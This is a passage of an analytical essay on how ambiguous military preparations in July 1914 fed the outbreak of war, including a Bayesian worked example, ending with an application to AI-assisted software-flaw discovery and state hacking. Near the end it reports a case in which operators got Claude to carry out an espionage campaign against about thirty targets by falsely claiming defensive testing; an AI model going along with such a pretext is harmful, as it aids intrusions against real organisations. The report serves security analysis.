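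The White Book's weakest claims are about who fired first. It says that Russia began the war by crossing the frontier on the afternoon of 1 August, and that "France opened hostilities" the next morning. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. On 2 August French troops still had orders to stay out of Germany, and they had spent the previous three days behind the ten-kilometre line. The White Book's narrative never mentions that line. Small patrols may have strayed over either border, but neither government had ordered an invasion.

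The authors concluded from the mobilization and the denials that Russia "wanted war". But their account of July begins by saying that Germany was "perfectly aware", when it gave Austria-Hungary a free hand, that a war on Serbia might bring in Russia. Before there were any preparations to interpret, then, German leaders already expected Russia to react, so the reaction alone was weak evidence that Russia wanted war.

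## German preparations as seen from Paris and St Petersburg

On 28 July, Joffre became convinced that Germany had been preparing in secret for a week. On the same day, if Trachtenberg has the date right, Moltke warned Bethmann that Germany's neighbours would soon be able to mobilize faster than Germany. Each general thought his own country was falling behind. Joffre greatly overestimated what Germany had done by then. But the German General Staff was hiding a plan for a surprise attack in Belgium, which made German mobilization more dangerous than he or the Russians could tell.

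### What Germany had ordered by 30 July

The German General Staff's own list, in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg*, begins on 26 July with preparations to dam the Netze and Obra, two rivers in the east, so that the army could flood their valleys. The staff explained that flooding had to start early to work. Flooding is about as defensive as a military measure can be, since an army cannot easily advance across a valley it has flooded. But Germany planned to hold the east while it attacked France, so a water barrier there would free troops for the west.

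On 27 July, Bethmann ordered railway officials, but not soldiers, to keep a closer watch on lines near the borders and around Berlin. Most of the other orders came on 29 July. At 1 p.m. the army told troops on training grounds to return to their garrisons, and at 10.40 p.m. it recalled men on leave. At 11.30 p.m. it ordered soldiers to guard exposed railway lines and start building defensive positions on state land. Much of this began only on 30 July, when Germany also started preparing its border fortresses for war and put the fleet on guard.

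The General Staff claimed that Germany had waited as long as it could and had carefully avoided anything that might look like preparing to mobilize. Its list has no special measures for 28 July. But Weapons and Warfare's *Initial Border and Railway Security Operations in the West*, a detailed account from the German side, records that on that day the War Ministry recalled the absent troops who would have to march first in a mobilization. They were to guard the border and carry out "certain special tasks".

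The list also omits an order of 27 July that recalled soldiers of the Bavarian regiments at Metz from harvest leave. Wegerer (1927) records the order in a note in *Das Französische Gelbbuch von 1914*, an annotated German edition of the Yellow Book, France's published diplomatic papers. Wegerer was defending Germany against the charge of having started the war, so he had no reason to invent an early German measure. France's envoy in Munich had heard of the recall by 29 July. He reported that the army was passing it off as a change to the autumn exercises, much as Russia moved its frontier troops "under the cloak of manoeuvres".

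Germany had therefore taken more quiet measures by 28 July than its General Staff later admitted, but its preparations were no further along than those of its rivals. France had recalled all its soldiers from leave on 27 July, two days before Germany's general recall, and Russia had started both of its schedules of preparatory measures on 26 July.

Germany posted the railway guards because it feared French raids. German staff officers thought that France might blow up bridges and tunnels, bomb trains crossing the Rhine or send cavalry across the border, possibly before declaring war. They also thought France might suddenly attack the western defences of Metz. The French official who saw sentries on a German bridge could not have known that they were there to guard against a French attack.

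### How a rumour became a secret mobilization

Joffre's alarm on 28 July came from a dispatch that Jules Cambon, the French ambassador in Berlin, had written a week earlier. Cambon had heard that Germany had already sent a preliminary mobilization order to all the classes of men due to receive one in times of tension. He thought the Germans could do this without upsetting the public or risking leaks. He added that the step was not sensational and that, as earlier cases had shown, mobilization did not necessarily follow.

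The dispatch is dated 21 July but reached Paris only on the 28th, a delay that Van Evera calls mysterious. Joffre concluded that Germany had spent at least seven days carrying out its plan for periods of tension and that "our normal methods of investigation had not revealed this fact to ...". He thought Germany could reach "a condition of mobilization that was almost complete" in this way.

Wegerer traces Cambon's information to a rumour that some German reservists had received notice that mobilization was possible. On 22 July the Russian chargé d'affaires in Berlin reported hearing it from the French naval attaché, who had heard it from his British colleague. Neither attaché had checked it, and the Russian embassy could not, because its naval attaché had only just arrived and its military attaché was away. The chargé added that Germany had sent similar notices in 1911 and late in 1912. The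 crises of those years had not led to a war between Germany and its neighbours, so even a true report would have been weak evidence of a coming attack.

The rumour concerned only "some" reservists, but Cambon's dispatch referred to all the relevant classes, and Joffre came to believe that the German army was close to mobilization. After the war, a commission of the peace conference cited the dispatch as evidence that German mobilization had begun on 21 July. Wegerer answers with a travel list showing that reservists training at Arys, in East Prussia, were sent home on 22 July.

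Joffre also wrongly took French agents' failure to find anything as a sign of how well Germany could hide its preparations. If every quiet report counts as proof of good concealment, no observation can reassure the observer. Suppose a secret German mobilization had an even chance of escaping French agents for a week. A week without reports should then have halved the odds that one was under way.

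Joffre had some grounds for thinking Germany could hide its preparations. Before the crisis, France had obtained a German planning document describing "quiet measures" that could precede mobilization, including "a discreet assembly of complementary personnel and materiel". According to the document, these measures would give Germany advantages that other armies could not easily match. But the document described what German planners hoped to do in some future crisis, and Joffre read it as a guide to what they were doing in July 1914.

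### Sazonov and the personal notices

Sazonov had the same fear about how Germany called up its reservists. He wrote in his memoirs that the Germans could do much of the work of mobilization quietly "by means of personal notices to the reservists", and that Russia could partly offset this by mobilizing in good time.

According to Wegerer, Germany had stopped using such notices for mobilization in 1900 and had since given reservists their instructions when they left active service. Wegerer reprints the order held by Karl Budweg, a reservist from Schöneberg in Berlin. Once mobilization was publicly announced, Budweg was to go to a particular schoolyard on the fourth day, without waiting for another order. This system was fast because the army only had to announce a date. It also made a secret general call-up very difficult, because the announcement had to reach millions of men and sending them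 new notices would have disrupted the plan.

Germany could still have brought in smaller numbers of men and called it something else, such as training. Wegerer acknowledges that some reservists were doing their usual annual training in July. Russia's own regulation allowed it to reinforce frontier units through training exercises, so Russian officers knew how well this could work.

The Russians also remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia in 1912 without their intelligence noticing. Van Evera quotes one observer who thought this made Russia less willing to delay in 1914. On 29 July, Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg, reported that the Russian General Staff had found Austria-Hungary mobilizing in Galicia, and that Russia would therefore order its partial mobilization that night. Wegerer notes that a German parliamentary committee later found the claim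 about Galicia to be false.

The table compares the German measures in these accounts with what French and Russian leaders believed.

| Date | What Germany had done | What its rivals believed |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 July | No known measures; reservists going home from Arys | Cambon: reservists have received a preliminary mobilization order |
| 28 July | Flood preparations, closer watch on railways, harvest leave cancelled at Metz, some troops recalled | Joffre: a week of secret measures, which could lead to almost complete mobilization |
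| 29 July | Orders to return troops to garrison, end leave, guard railways with soldiers and build positions | Joffre: "a sort of secret mobilization" opposite Russia |
| 30 July | Work on border fortresses, fleet on guard | Sazonov: Germany may use any delay to finish preparing in secret |
| 31 July | Imminent danger of war; no reservists called up | Joffre: each day's delay will cost France fifteen to twenty kilometres |
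| 1 August | General mobilization, at 5 p.m. | Joffre: Germany is able to conceal a mobilization |

Reports from inside Germany were often partly right, which made them harder to dismiss. On 29 July, the French consul general in Frankfurt reported that guards were posted on bridges and railways, which was plausible, and that several regiments had arrived in field equipment, which Wegerer says never happened. The next day, the British vice-consul at Emden understood that local reservists had joined troops going to the island of Borkum and that mobilization notices had gone up. Germany was readying troops to defend Borkum that day, but they were active soldiers rather than reservists, and Germany had not yet ordered mobilization.

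The published papers exaggerate what Russia and France knew. A French telegram of 31 July in the Yellow Book presents Russia's general mobilization as a response to Austria-Hungary's general mobilization and to six days of secret German measures. But Russia had issued its order the evening before Austria-Hungary issued its own. *Die Phase der Verhandlungen* warns that the Yellow Book contains falsified documents, so this telegram is better evidence of the public case France wanted to make than of what Sazonov believed at the time.

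### What Germany announced

At 1 p.m. on 31 July, Germany announced imminent danger of war. *Mobilization-1914* lists this as the first of three legal steps, followed by a state of siege and a state of war. The announcement put into force all the measures the army had prepared in peacetime to protect the frontiers, railways and coast. Officials tightened controls on passengers and mail crossing the border, stopped international telephone calls and private wireless messages, and suspended public freight traffic in the border districts.

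According to Weapons and Warfare, the German army called up no reservists and moved no units from the interior. The corps already stationed along the frontier guarded it at peacetime strength. This was close to what France had allowed its covering force to do the day before. The German measures differed in that mobilization followed only twenty-eight hours later.

Germany was fairly open about these steps. Van Evera notes that Germany told France about its preliminary measures of 29 July and those of 31 July, and warned Russia on the 29th that it would respond to a partial mobilization. These disclosures don't seem to have calmed either government. France moved up part of its covering force on 30 July. According to the Russian foreign ministry's record for the 29th, officials wondered whether German diplomacy was meant "to lull us to sleep" while Germany prepared. On 1 August, a day after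 the proclamation, Joffre was still talking about how much Germany could conceal.

Germany's announcements came with threats. Schoen told Viviani about the proclamation at 7 p.m. on 31 July, when he also delivered the ultimatum to France. Viviani soon concluded that Germany was determined to fight France. The crisis is therefore not a good test of whether an announcement without a demand would have been more reassuring.

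The measures also made it harder for French officials to check what Germany's newly announced legal state involved. The German government banned news of troop movements when it announced military measures on the frontier. French officials could no longer telephone someone in Germany to confirm that reservists were still at home, and travellers who might have told them had more trouble crossing the border.

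Germany told Russia in its ultimatum, as quoted by Mental Floss, that "we ourselves have taken no mobilization measures". This was true in roughly the same narrow sense as Sukhomlinov's word of honour on 26 July. Germany had called up no reservists, but it had recalled the troops who would march first.

### Liège

Germany said nothing about Liège. According to *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), the city lies in a gap about sixteen kilometres wide between the Netherlands and the Ardennes, and a ring of twelve forts protected it. Germany's plan avoided Dutch territory, so much of the force attacking France had to pass through this gap. Erich Ludendorff, as head of the General Staff's mobilization and deployment section, drafted a plan to take Liège by a sudden attack, or *Handstreich*.

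As Moltke had argued before the war, the attack on Liège had to come before the Belgians could dig in between the forts. Germany also needed to capture the city's railway junction with its tunnels and bridges intact, and the Belgians could destroy them if they had warning. Moltke wrote that success would require "meticulous preparation and surprise".

The plan depended on surprise, so it had to be kept secret even within the German government. According to *August 3, 1914*, an online history, only the General Staff knew about it, and the staff took particular care to keep it from the Kaiser, who gossiped. If that is right, Bethmann did not know one of the main reasons his warning to Russia on 26 July that "mobilization means war" was true.

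This made the warning much less informative. A Russian minister could take it as a statement of policy, which Germany might change if talks went well. Russia's own army could mobilize and then wait, and on 1 August the Tsar still hoped that Germany's would too. If Germany had explained that its troops had to be in Belgium within days, the Russians might have understood how little time mobilization would leave for diplomacy, but the explanation would have given away the attack.

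The plan also undermined one of the best ways to tell defence from attack. In Lorraine, a lack of troop trains from the interior was good evidence that the French were not about to invade. But the German attack on Liège, by a reinforced corps put together for the purpose, could not wait for the rest of the army to assemble. When Germany occupied Luxembourg, parts of two regiments that had not finished mobilizing went ahead by armoured train, car and bicycle to seize the railways. So a French observer who correctly reported on 31 July that German frontier units were still at peacetime strength could not have ruled out an invasion two days later.

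The "special tasks" in the War Ministry's recall of 28 July may well have included attacking Liège and Luxembourg, though Weapons and Warfare does not identify them. If so, Germany was using the same order that day to prepare an attack and to guard the border.

Even Germany's restraint on the frontier is hard to interpret. Its troops had standing orders not to send patrols or aircraft into France or Belgium before the high command began hostilities, unless the enemy crossed first. Moltke telephoned the corps commander at Metz on the night of 1 August to repeat this. The rule lowered the risk of an accidental clash, as the French ten-kilometre line did. It also protected the planned surprise attack on Liège, because a German patrol caught in Belgium would have alerted the defenders.

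The Belgian defenders were on alert anyway. On 29 July, the French minister in Brussels reported that Belgium was doing everything it could to defend its neutrality, and that a sudden German move against France would surprise nobody there. According to *August 4, 1914*, the German staff knew by 31 July that Belgium's Third Division had mobilized to hold the ground between the forts, adding thousands of defenders to the number in the German plan. Moltke's attack could succeed only if it came before the Belgians had fortified these gaps, and that was already becoming less likely before Germany ordered mobilization. The German army still entered Belgium on 4 August.

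The Belgian trenches were obviously defensive, but they gave Germany more to lose by waiting, because each day of digging made Liège harder to take. Van Evera counts the German attack as pre-emptive because its purpose was to forestall Belgium's defence. Better ways of telling defence from attack would not have eased this pressure, because the defence itself threatened the German plan.

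## Did the ambiguity cause the war?

Historians have settled most of the dates and orders of late July 1914, but they still disagree about what Germany would have done if Russia and France had not recalled their soldiers from leave. The ambiguity helped cause the war only if leaders could not tell or misjudged what a rival was doing, and would have acted differently with better information. If German leaders wanted a war anyway, it made little difference whether they read the Russian measures correctly.

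The German historian Fritz Fischer came close to that view. In books published in 1961 and 1969, he argued that Germany wanted a war with Russia and France, and waited for Russia to mobilize so that it could blame Russia. Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, replies that Fischer largely ignored the Russian measures short of general mobilization, and so missed what the German generals were reacting to. Van Evera puts much of the blame on the belief that attackers had the advantage, which made a small lead seem decisive.

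### What a day's lead was worth

Van Evera tests whether the war was pre-emptive by asking why governments took five steps: Russia's preparatory measures, partial mobilization and general mobilization, France's preparatory measures, and the German attack on Liège. He counts the war as pre-emptive if Russia and France mobilized to get ahead of Germany or to avoid falling behind.

Few of the people involved left clear testimony about their motives, so he infers them. Leaders talked as though a delay of one to three days could be disastrous. Many of them thought a state could prepare in secret for about that long, and their governments tried to hide four of the five steps. Krivoshein told the Russian cabinet on 24 July that nobody wanted war, but on 30 July he warned Sazonov that delay meant "marching toward a certain catastrophe". Yanushkevich told Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before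 it had drawn its sword.

Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". He thinks the incentive to move first came from the belief that attackers had the advantage, the chance to mobilize secretly for a short time, and the reserve systems that let armies multiply their strength in two weeks. Without the belief in attack, the other two would have mattered much less.

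His argument works best for Russia's general mobilization, where the generals urged the foreign minister not to delay and he urged the Tsar in turn. It explains less about Germany and France. Bethmann let Russia mobilize first, although Moltke was worried about losing days. On 30 and 31 July the French cabinet refused to call up reservists, despite Joffre's warning that delay would lose territory. Both governments took the generals' warnings seriously but still gave up time to gain political support.

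The historian Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in Jervis and colleagues, goes further and argues that the belief in attack affected strategy but never policy in France and Britain, and that Russia's leaders had no motive for pre-emption because they knew their army was too weak. The point about Russia seems wrong, because a weak and slow army has more to lose from starting last, as Yanushkevich was telling Sazonov.

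### A worked example

Whether a state pre-empts depends on how likely it thinks an attack is and how much worse off it thinks it would be if it waited for one. Invented numbers make it easier to see how a military preparation affects both judgements.

Suppose German officials think there is a 20% chance that Russia means to attack, and then learn that it has recalled its soldiers from leave and readied its frontier troops. Suppose also that 95% of states planning an attack would take these steps, as would 80% of states that were only taking precautions. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a state planning an attack, and 190 of those states would take these steps. So would 640 of the 800 states only taking precautions. Attackers therefore make up 190 of the 830 states that take these steps, or about 23%, so the news raises the officials' estimate by only about three percentage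 points.

Now suppose Russia instead pulls its troops back in a way that 80% of precautionary states would accept but only 30% of attackers would. That leaves 60 attackers among 700 cases, or about 9%. The pull-back is much more informative than the recall because attackers are so much less likely than precautionary states to accept it.

In the earlier example, acting is better than waiting when *L*/*C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* is the loss from waiting if an attack is coming, and *C* is the loss from a needless war.

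| What Germany sees (all numbers invented) | Attackers who would do it | Precautionary states that would do it | Chance of attack afterwards | Acting pays if *L*/*C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% | 4.0 |
| A measure that speeds mobilization | 95% | 80% | 23% | 3.4 |
| A pull-back | 30% | 80% | 9% | 10.7 |
| Both together | 95% and 30% | 80% and 80% | 10% | 9.0 |

The last row assumes that, among attackers and among precautionary states alike, taking the measure makes a pull-back neither more nor less likely.

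If *L* starts at three times *C*, Germany should wait. Learning of the recall lowers the threshold to 3.4, which is still above three, so Germany should keep waiting. But the recall also lets Russia mobilize faster, so an attack would now do more damage before Germany was ready. If this raises *L* to four and a half times *C*, Germany should act, even if attackers and precautionary states were equally likely to recall their soldiers, because *p* would then stay at 20% and the threshold at four.

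A convincing pull-back could have offset this. With both the recall and the pull-back, the threshold is nine, so Germany should wait even if *L* is four and a half times *C*. The French ten-kilometre line was a much weaker signal, because an attacker would have given up little by drawing it. If 75% of attackers would have drawn such a line, compared with 80% of precautionary states, seeing it would have lowered the estimated chance of facing an attacker only from 20% to 19%.

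Making no military preparations in the Warsaw and Vilna districts would have been a better signal, but only because it would have left Russia vulnerable in the war with Germany that its officers expected.

The example also depends on *C*, which people tend to forget when they argue about Russian intentions. A leader who expects to fight Russia in three years anyway, on worse terms, will not think a needless war now does much harm. Halving *C* doubles *L*/*C*, from three to six in the example, and Germany would then attack even if Russia had taken no military measures. If *C* were zero or negative, because Germany preferred war to peace, even a tiny chance of a Russian attack would be enough. Most of the argument over Fischer is about how low *C* was in July 1914.

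### Whether Germany preferred war

German leaders left plenty of evidence that they thought Germany's position would weaken with time. Van Evera quotes a letter of 18 July from Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, to the ambassador in London. Jagow expected Russia to be ready in a few years and to crush Germany by weight of numbers. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, "but if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to ...". After the war, Jagow recalled that Moltke had asked him in the spring of 1914 to pursue a policy of provoking a war soon. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

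They had in mind a real Russian programme to enlarge the peacetime army by 40% over four years. The Tsar approved the plan in October 1913, and according to 1914-1918-online it became final on 7 July 1914, two days after Wilhelm promised to support Austria-Hungary. Germany would have faced this threat whatever Russian regiments did in the last week of July.

Jagow's letter supports both the view that German leaders wanted a war and the view that they only accepted the risk of one. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow argued Russia was not ready to fight and so might stay out of a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Fischer paraphrased this as a case for war now and added a phrase about a struggle between "Teuton and Slav" that does not appear in the letter. Schuker concedes that the phrase is missing but thinks Jagow was unmistakably, if implicitly, arguing for preventive war. Jagow seems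 to have hoped that Russia would stay out and to have thought that a war now would be tolerable if it did not.

Trachtenberg found a worse problem in Fischer's account of 30 July. Fischer quoted Bethmann as telling Prussian ministers that Russia did not want war and that its mobilization was not comparable to a western one. Fischer took this as an admission that Russia's general mobilization was harmless and that Germany used it as a pretext. But Berlin did not learn of the general mobilization until the next morning. Bethmann was repeating Sazonov's defence of the partial mobilization, and he went on to object to it. He had heard the innocent explanation of what Russia was doing but had not accepted it.

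Fischer also claimed that German leaders had effectively decided on war at a meeting on 8 December 1912, when Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait because the navy was not ready. Fischer cited a memorandum by Bethmann as evidence that Bethmann then began preparing the public for war, but the memorandum called the services' plans unworkable and forbade any press campaign for them. By 1988 Fischer was denying that he had ever said Germany planned the war far in advance, though Trachtenberg shows that he had said so.

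The political scientist Dale Copeland, also writing in Jervis and colleagues, defends a version of the thesis that does not depend on Fischer's handling of documents. Following earlier work by Jack Levy, he asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He thinks Germany preferred, in order, a continental war with Austria-Hungary at its side, a local war in the Balkans, a negotiated peace, the status quo, and a war without its ally. As Copeland reads Trachtenberg, Germany ranked a continental war below the local war, the negotiated peace and the status quo. In terms of the example, Copeland thinks *C* was negative, and Trachtenberg thinks it was positive.

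Copeland relies heavily on the events of 1 August. Germany declared war on Russia that day although it would not be ready to fight there for weeks, and he thinks the purpose was to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a settlement. The British ambassador in St Petersburg had heard from a neutral diplomat that a German official said his government's only fear was that Russia would back down. That evening a mistaken report suggested that Britain would keep France neutral, so Wilhelm wanted to halt the advance in the west. Moltke protested that this would throw the army into disarray, then added, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well."

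This is good evidence that Moltke did not want peace on 1 August, but weaker evidence of what Germany wanted in early July. By 1 August the trains were moving, and Moltke, who believed that stopping them would leave his army helpless, had reason to fear a last-minute peace that might not hold. For early July, Copeland relies on Bethmann's remark on 8 July that Germany could win a war that came from the east, and that if no war came it would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that war was the first choice, but Bethmann could equally have meant that he expected Germany to gain either way.

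The mood in the war ministries doesn't help much to answer the question either. A Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the Berlin ministry on 31 July, after the news of Russian mobilization. But a day earlier, the Russian attaché in Paris had noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French General Staff at such favourable conditions for war. Copeland explains that the French were pleased because they already thought war was inevitable and were glad to have Russia with them. The officers in Berlin could also have believed war was inevitable. The Kaiser, by contrast, wrote on 30 July that a net had suddenly been thrown over Germany's head.

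On this evidence, German leaders expected a war to do little harm, but nobody has shown that they preferred one from the start. If so, the ambiguity still mattered, because a government that half expects to fight within three years will act on much weaker signs of a threat than one that thinks a needless war would be a catastrophe and so can tolerate considerable uncertainty about its neighbour.

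### Preparations that looked like a bluff

Clark and Trachtenberg put more weight on what Russia did. Clark writes that the decisions of 24 and 25 July "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war". Trachtenberg agrees that the decisions were very risky and thinks they did much to alarm the German generals.

Unlike the generals, Chancellor Bethmann mainly wanted to know whether Russia would fight for Serbia at all, rather than whether it was preparing to defend itself or to attack Germany. On 18 July Arthur Zimmermann, a senior official in the German Foreign Office, was counting on Russia to bluff, because he thought Russians liked to threaten with the sword but not to draw it for others. A Bavarian diplomat reported that even on 30 July Bethmann was unsure whether the Russian and French measures were a "simple bluff".

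Secret preparations were a poor way to answer him because they alarmed the German officials concerned with mobilization timetables without persuading the one who could have restrained Austria-Hungary.

Bethmann changed course after Russia acted openly. In Trachtenberg's account, he gave up hope of keeping the war local when he heard the news of Russia's partial mobilization on 29 July. At three the next morning, he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution and wrote that Germany must refuse to be "dragged by Vienna, wantonly and without regard to our advice", into a world war. The announced measure against Austria-Hungary had apparently done more for peace within a few hours than Russia's quiet preparations had in four days.

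On 29 July Grey also warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, and Van Evera thinks it was the loss of British neutrality that made Germany try to calm the crisis. News of the warning and of Russia's partial mobilization arrived too close together to separate their effects. Van Evera also writes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chancellor Bethmann spent that night pressing Vienna to settle. Perhaps the generals and the chancellor drew opposite conclusions from the same news. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann himself felt pulled both ways.

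By then Grey was making Germany valuable offers. On 29 July he said he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary if it accepted mediation. On 31 July he was ready to tell Russia and France that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The German government had probably learned of Russia's general mobilization before he drafted that message.

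Trachtenberg thinks it is largely correct that the Russian generals wrecked a settlement by moving a day or two too early. But he also points out that governments had begun to look for a settlement only because war had become likely, and that the military measures that cut the talks short had helped to start them. Schuker doubts the talks had much chance of success, because he thinks Germany never intended to make Austria-Hungary accept mediation. Bethmann's telegram is evidence against Schuker's view, but it is weak evidence of a new policy because it was a single message, sent in the middle of the night after more than three weeks of German encouragement to Austria-Hungary.

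### The winter of 1912 to 1913

Less than two years earlier, Russia and Austria-Hungary had faced each other across the same border for months without fighting. In October 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies went to war with the Ottoman Empire. Serbian troops were soon heading for the Adriatic coast, where Austria-Hungary was determined to deny Serbia a port. Austria-Hungary strengthened its army in Galicia, the province facing Russia, without Russian intelligence noticing.

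In November the Russian war minister, Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that this could lead to a war Russia was not prepared for. According to Kokovtsov's memoirs, which Trachtenberg cites, Sukhomlinov replied that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. Most of the ministers seemed to take Sukhomlinov's side. But Kokovtsov persuaded the Tsar to drop the mobilization and instead extend the service of the conscripts who were due to go home.

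Kokovtsov had reasons to flatter himself, and Lieven warns against accepting his account uncritically. Sukhomlinov may not have been as eager as he sounded. In July 1914 he again took a hard line in official meetings, but privately made sure Sazonov knew how weak the army was.

Keeping trained men in the ranks, which later became part of the first schedule of the Period Preparatory to War, could serve defence or attack. The troops in Galicia were also hard to interpret, since they could protect the province or invade Russian Poland.

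Germany supported Austria-Hungary in public but restrained it in private. On 2 December Bethmann warned in parliament that Germany would fight if another power attacked its ally. On 10 February 1913 he wrote to the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. In the letter, which Copeland quotes in Jervis and colleagues, he added that forcing the issue while there was a prospect of better conditions later would be "an error of incalculable magnitude". Moltke wrote to Conrad the same day that a European war was bound to come, but that the Slavs must be the aggressors.

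The two sides stood down by agreement in March 1913. Austria-Hungary reduced its units in Galicia, and Russia released the conscripts it had kept.

| | Winter of 1912 to 1913 | July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Austro-Hungarian measures | Stronger units in Galicia, opposite Russia | Mobilization against Serbia, then general mobilization |
| Russian measures | Conscripts kept past their release date | Period Preparatory to War, then partial and general mobilization |
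| Action against Serbia | Threats | Ultimatum, then war on 28 July |
| German advice to Vienna | Do not attack Serbia now | Act against Serbia; accept talks only from 30 July |
| Diplomatic outcome | The powers set Albania's borders, and Russia gave way | None before Germany declared war |
| Time available | About four months | Nine days from the ultimatum to Germany's declaration of war on Russia |

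Ambiguous preparations were therefore not enough to cause a war. For months, each army kept extra troops near the border that the other could have taken for an invasion force, but neither government acted on its worst fears.

Copeland thinks Germany prevented an Austro-Hungarian attack in 1912 because it was not ready for war. Its army was about to expand, and it had not finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships. By the summer of 1914 it was ready, so in his view it encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack. Bethmann's letter fits this explanation well, since he objected to the timing of a war with Serbia and said little against the idea. But the letter would also make sense if he expected a peaceful settlement and did not want his ally to spoil it.

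Other things had changed by 1914 as well. Russia gave way over Albania's borders at the end of 1912, so Austria-Hungary got much of what it wanted without fighting. Germany also still had its plan then for sending the main army east. And because Russia never mobilized in that crisis, German generals had no reason to begin the timetable for seizing Liège.

The new Russian regulation, which dates from the end of the crisis, may also have mattered. When Sukhomlinov asked for a mobilization in November 1912, Kokovtsov objected that it might mean war, and he won the argument. In July 1914 the regulation let the ministers begin with the preparatory period instead, so they could take a dangerous step without having that argument again. Kokovtsov had also lost his post early in 1914.

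In 1914, Russian officers remembered the surprise in Galicia. They could instead have concluded from the peaceful outcome that a rival's secret troop movements need not lead to war.

### How far the ambiguity mattered

The comparison suggests that the preparations were not the biggest cause of the war. In 1913 Germany told Austria-Hungary not to attack Serbia, but on 5 July 1914 it told Austria-Hungary to go ahead, before there were any Russian measures to misread. In his introduction to the forum, Jervis describes teaching the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who cannot trust each other both end up worse off. Occasionally a student asks who put the two people in that situation. For July 1914, the answer is mostly Austria-Hungary and Germany, although Trachtenberg would add Russia, because it had encouraged Serbia's ambitions in the years before.

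The ambiguity probably did its damage between 26 and 31 July. Sazonov and Joffre pressed for mobilization partly because they believed Germany was preparing in secret, and Joffre in particular was badly wrong about how much it had done. Russian secrecy gave Moltke a reason to hurry and left Bethmann thinking Russia might be bluffing. Each of these mistakes left less time for diplomacy, and by 30 July Grey and Bethmann needed only another day or two to find out whether a settlement was possible.

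Russia could have announced on 25 July exactly which districts it would mobilize if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, while visibly making no preparations in the Warsaw and Vilna districts. Bethmann, the German chancellor, might then have reached his position of 30 July before Austria-Hungary declared war on the 28th. But if he had ignored the announcement, Russia would have faced Germany with an unprepared frontier, and Russia's generals were not willing to take that risk based on a guess about how he would respond.

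## AI that finds software flaws for repair or for attack

A German patrol in 1914 could see a Russian cavalry regiment arrive, even if it could not tell why. A government can see much less of a rival's search for software flaws, because the search happens on the rival's own computers.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its developers never intended. Whoever finds one can report it to the program's maintainers, who write a correction called a patch, or can keep it secret and use it to break into computers that run the program. Maintainers want to know how dangerous a suspected flaw is, and the surest way to find out is to build a working attack and try it on a test machine. A careful defender can therefore end up with the same working attack that an attacker would use.

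Rivals also run much of the same software. American and Chinese companies both rely on open-source programs, which anyone may read and reuse, so a flaw that an American team finds in its own servers is probably in Chinese servers too.

Repair and attack look different only after the search, when the defender publishes a patch and the attacker does not. Even then, rivals learn little from the patch about other flaws. Suppose one state finds 100 flaws and reports them all, while another finds 105, reports 100 and keeps five secret. A rival sees 100 patches from each. In Jervis's terms, offense and defense are almost indistinguishable during the search, and afterwards they become easier to tell apart only for the flaws that somebody chose to reveal.

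### Buchanan's argument

The political scientist Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applied the security dilemma to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He notes that breaking into a well-guarded network takes time, so a government that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's power grid in a war must start in peacetime, much as Russia's generals wanted their preparations done before anyone ordered mobilization.

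Governments that only want to protect themselves also have a reason to break in, because the best place to learn what foreign hackers are planning is on the hackers' own machines. Buchanan gives the example of a group of Chinese hackers, whom US intelligence code-named Byzantine Candor, that had been targeting the US Defense Department. The National Security Agency (NSA) broke into computers the hackers used and learned about their methods and intended targets, which helped it defend American networks.

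A state that discovers such an intruder cannot tell the intruder's purpose. Access used for surveillance today could be used for sabotage next year, and the information gathered would help plan it. Buchanan argues that the state will tend to fear the worst and respond with its own intrusions, which the original intruder may then discover.

The intrusions Buchanan describes pose a harder problem than the covering force did in one respect. French troops could guard France from ten kilometres inside its border, but an intruder in the other side's networks, even one with a defensive purpose, cannot pull back without giving up the protection it came for.

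American and Chinese officials have both read intrusions this way. In February 2024, US agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators so it could disrupt them in a crisis. They argued that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied that American agencies had made the story up. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, and said this could have damaged communications, finance and power.

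The American argument about targets is a good one, since a water company holds few secrets worth stealing. But while the choice of target suggests sabotage rather than spying, it doesn't show that the sabotage is meant for a first strike. A state might also want to be able to disrupt its rival's water supply to deter an attack or retaliate for one.

Officials have begun to talk about AI in similar terms. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that advanced AI could transform attack and defence within months. China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had already attributed one such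 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. The operators had falsely told Claude that the work was defensive testing.

### Objections to it

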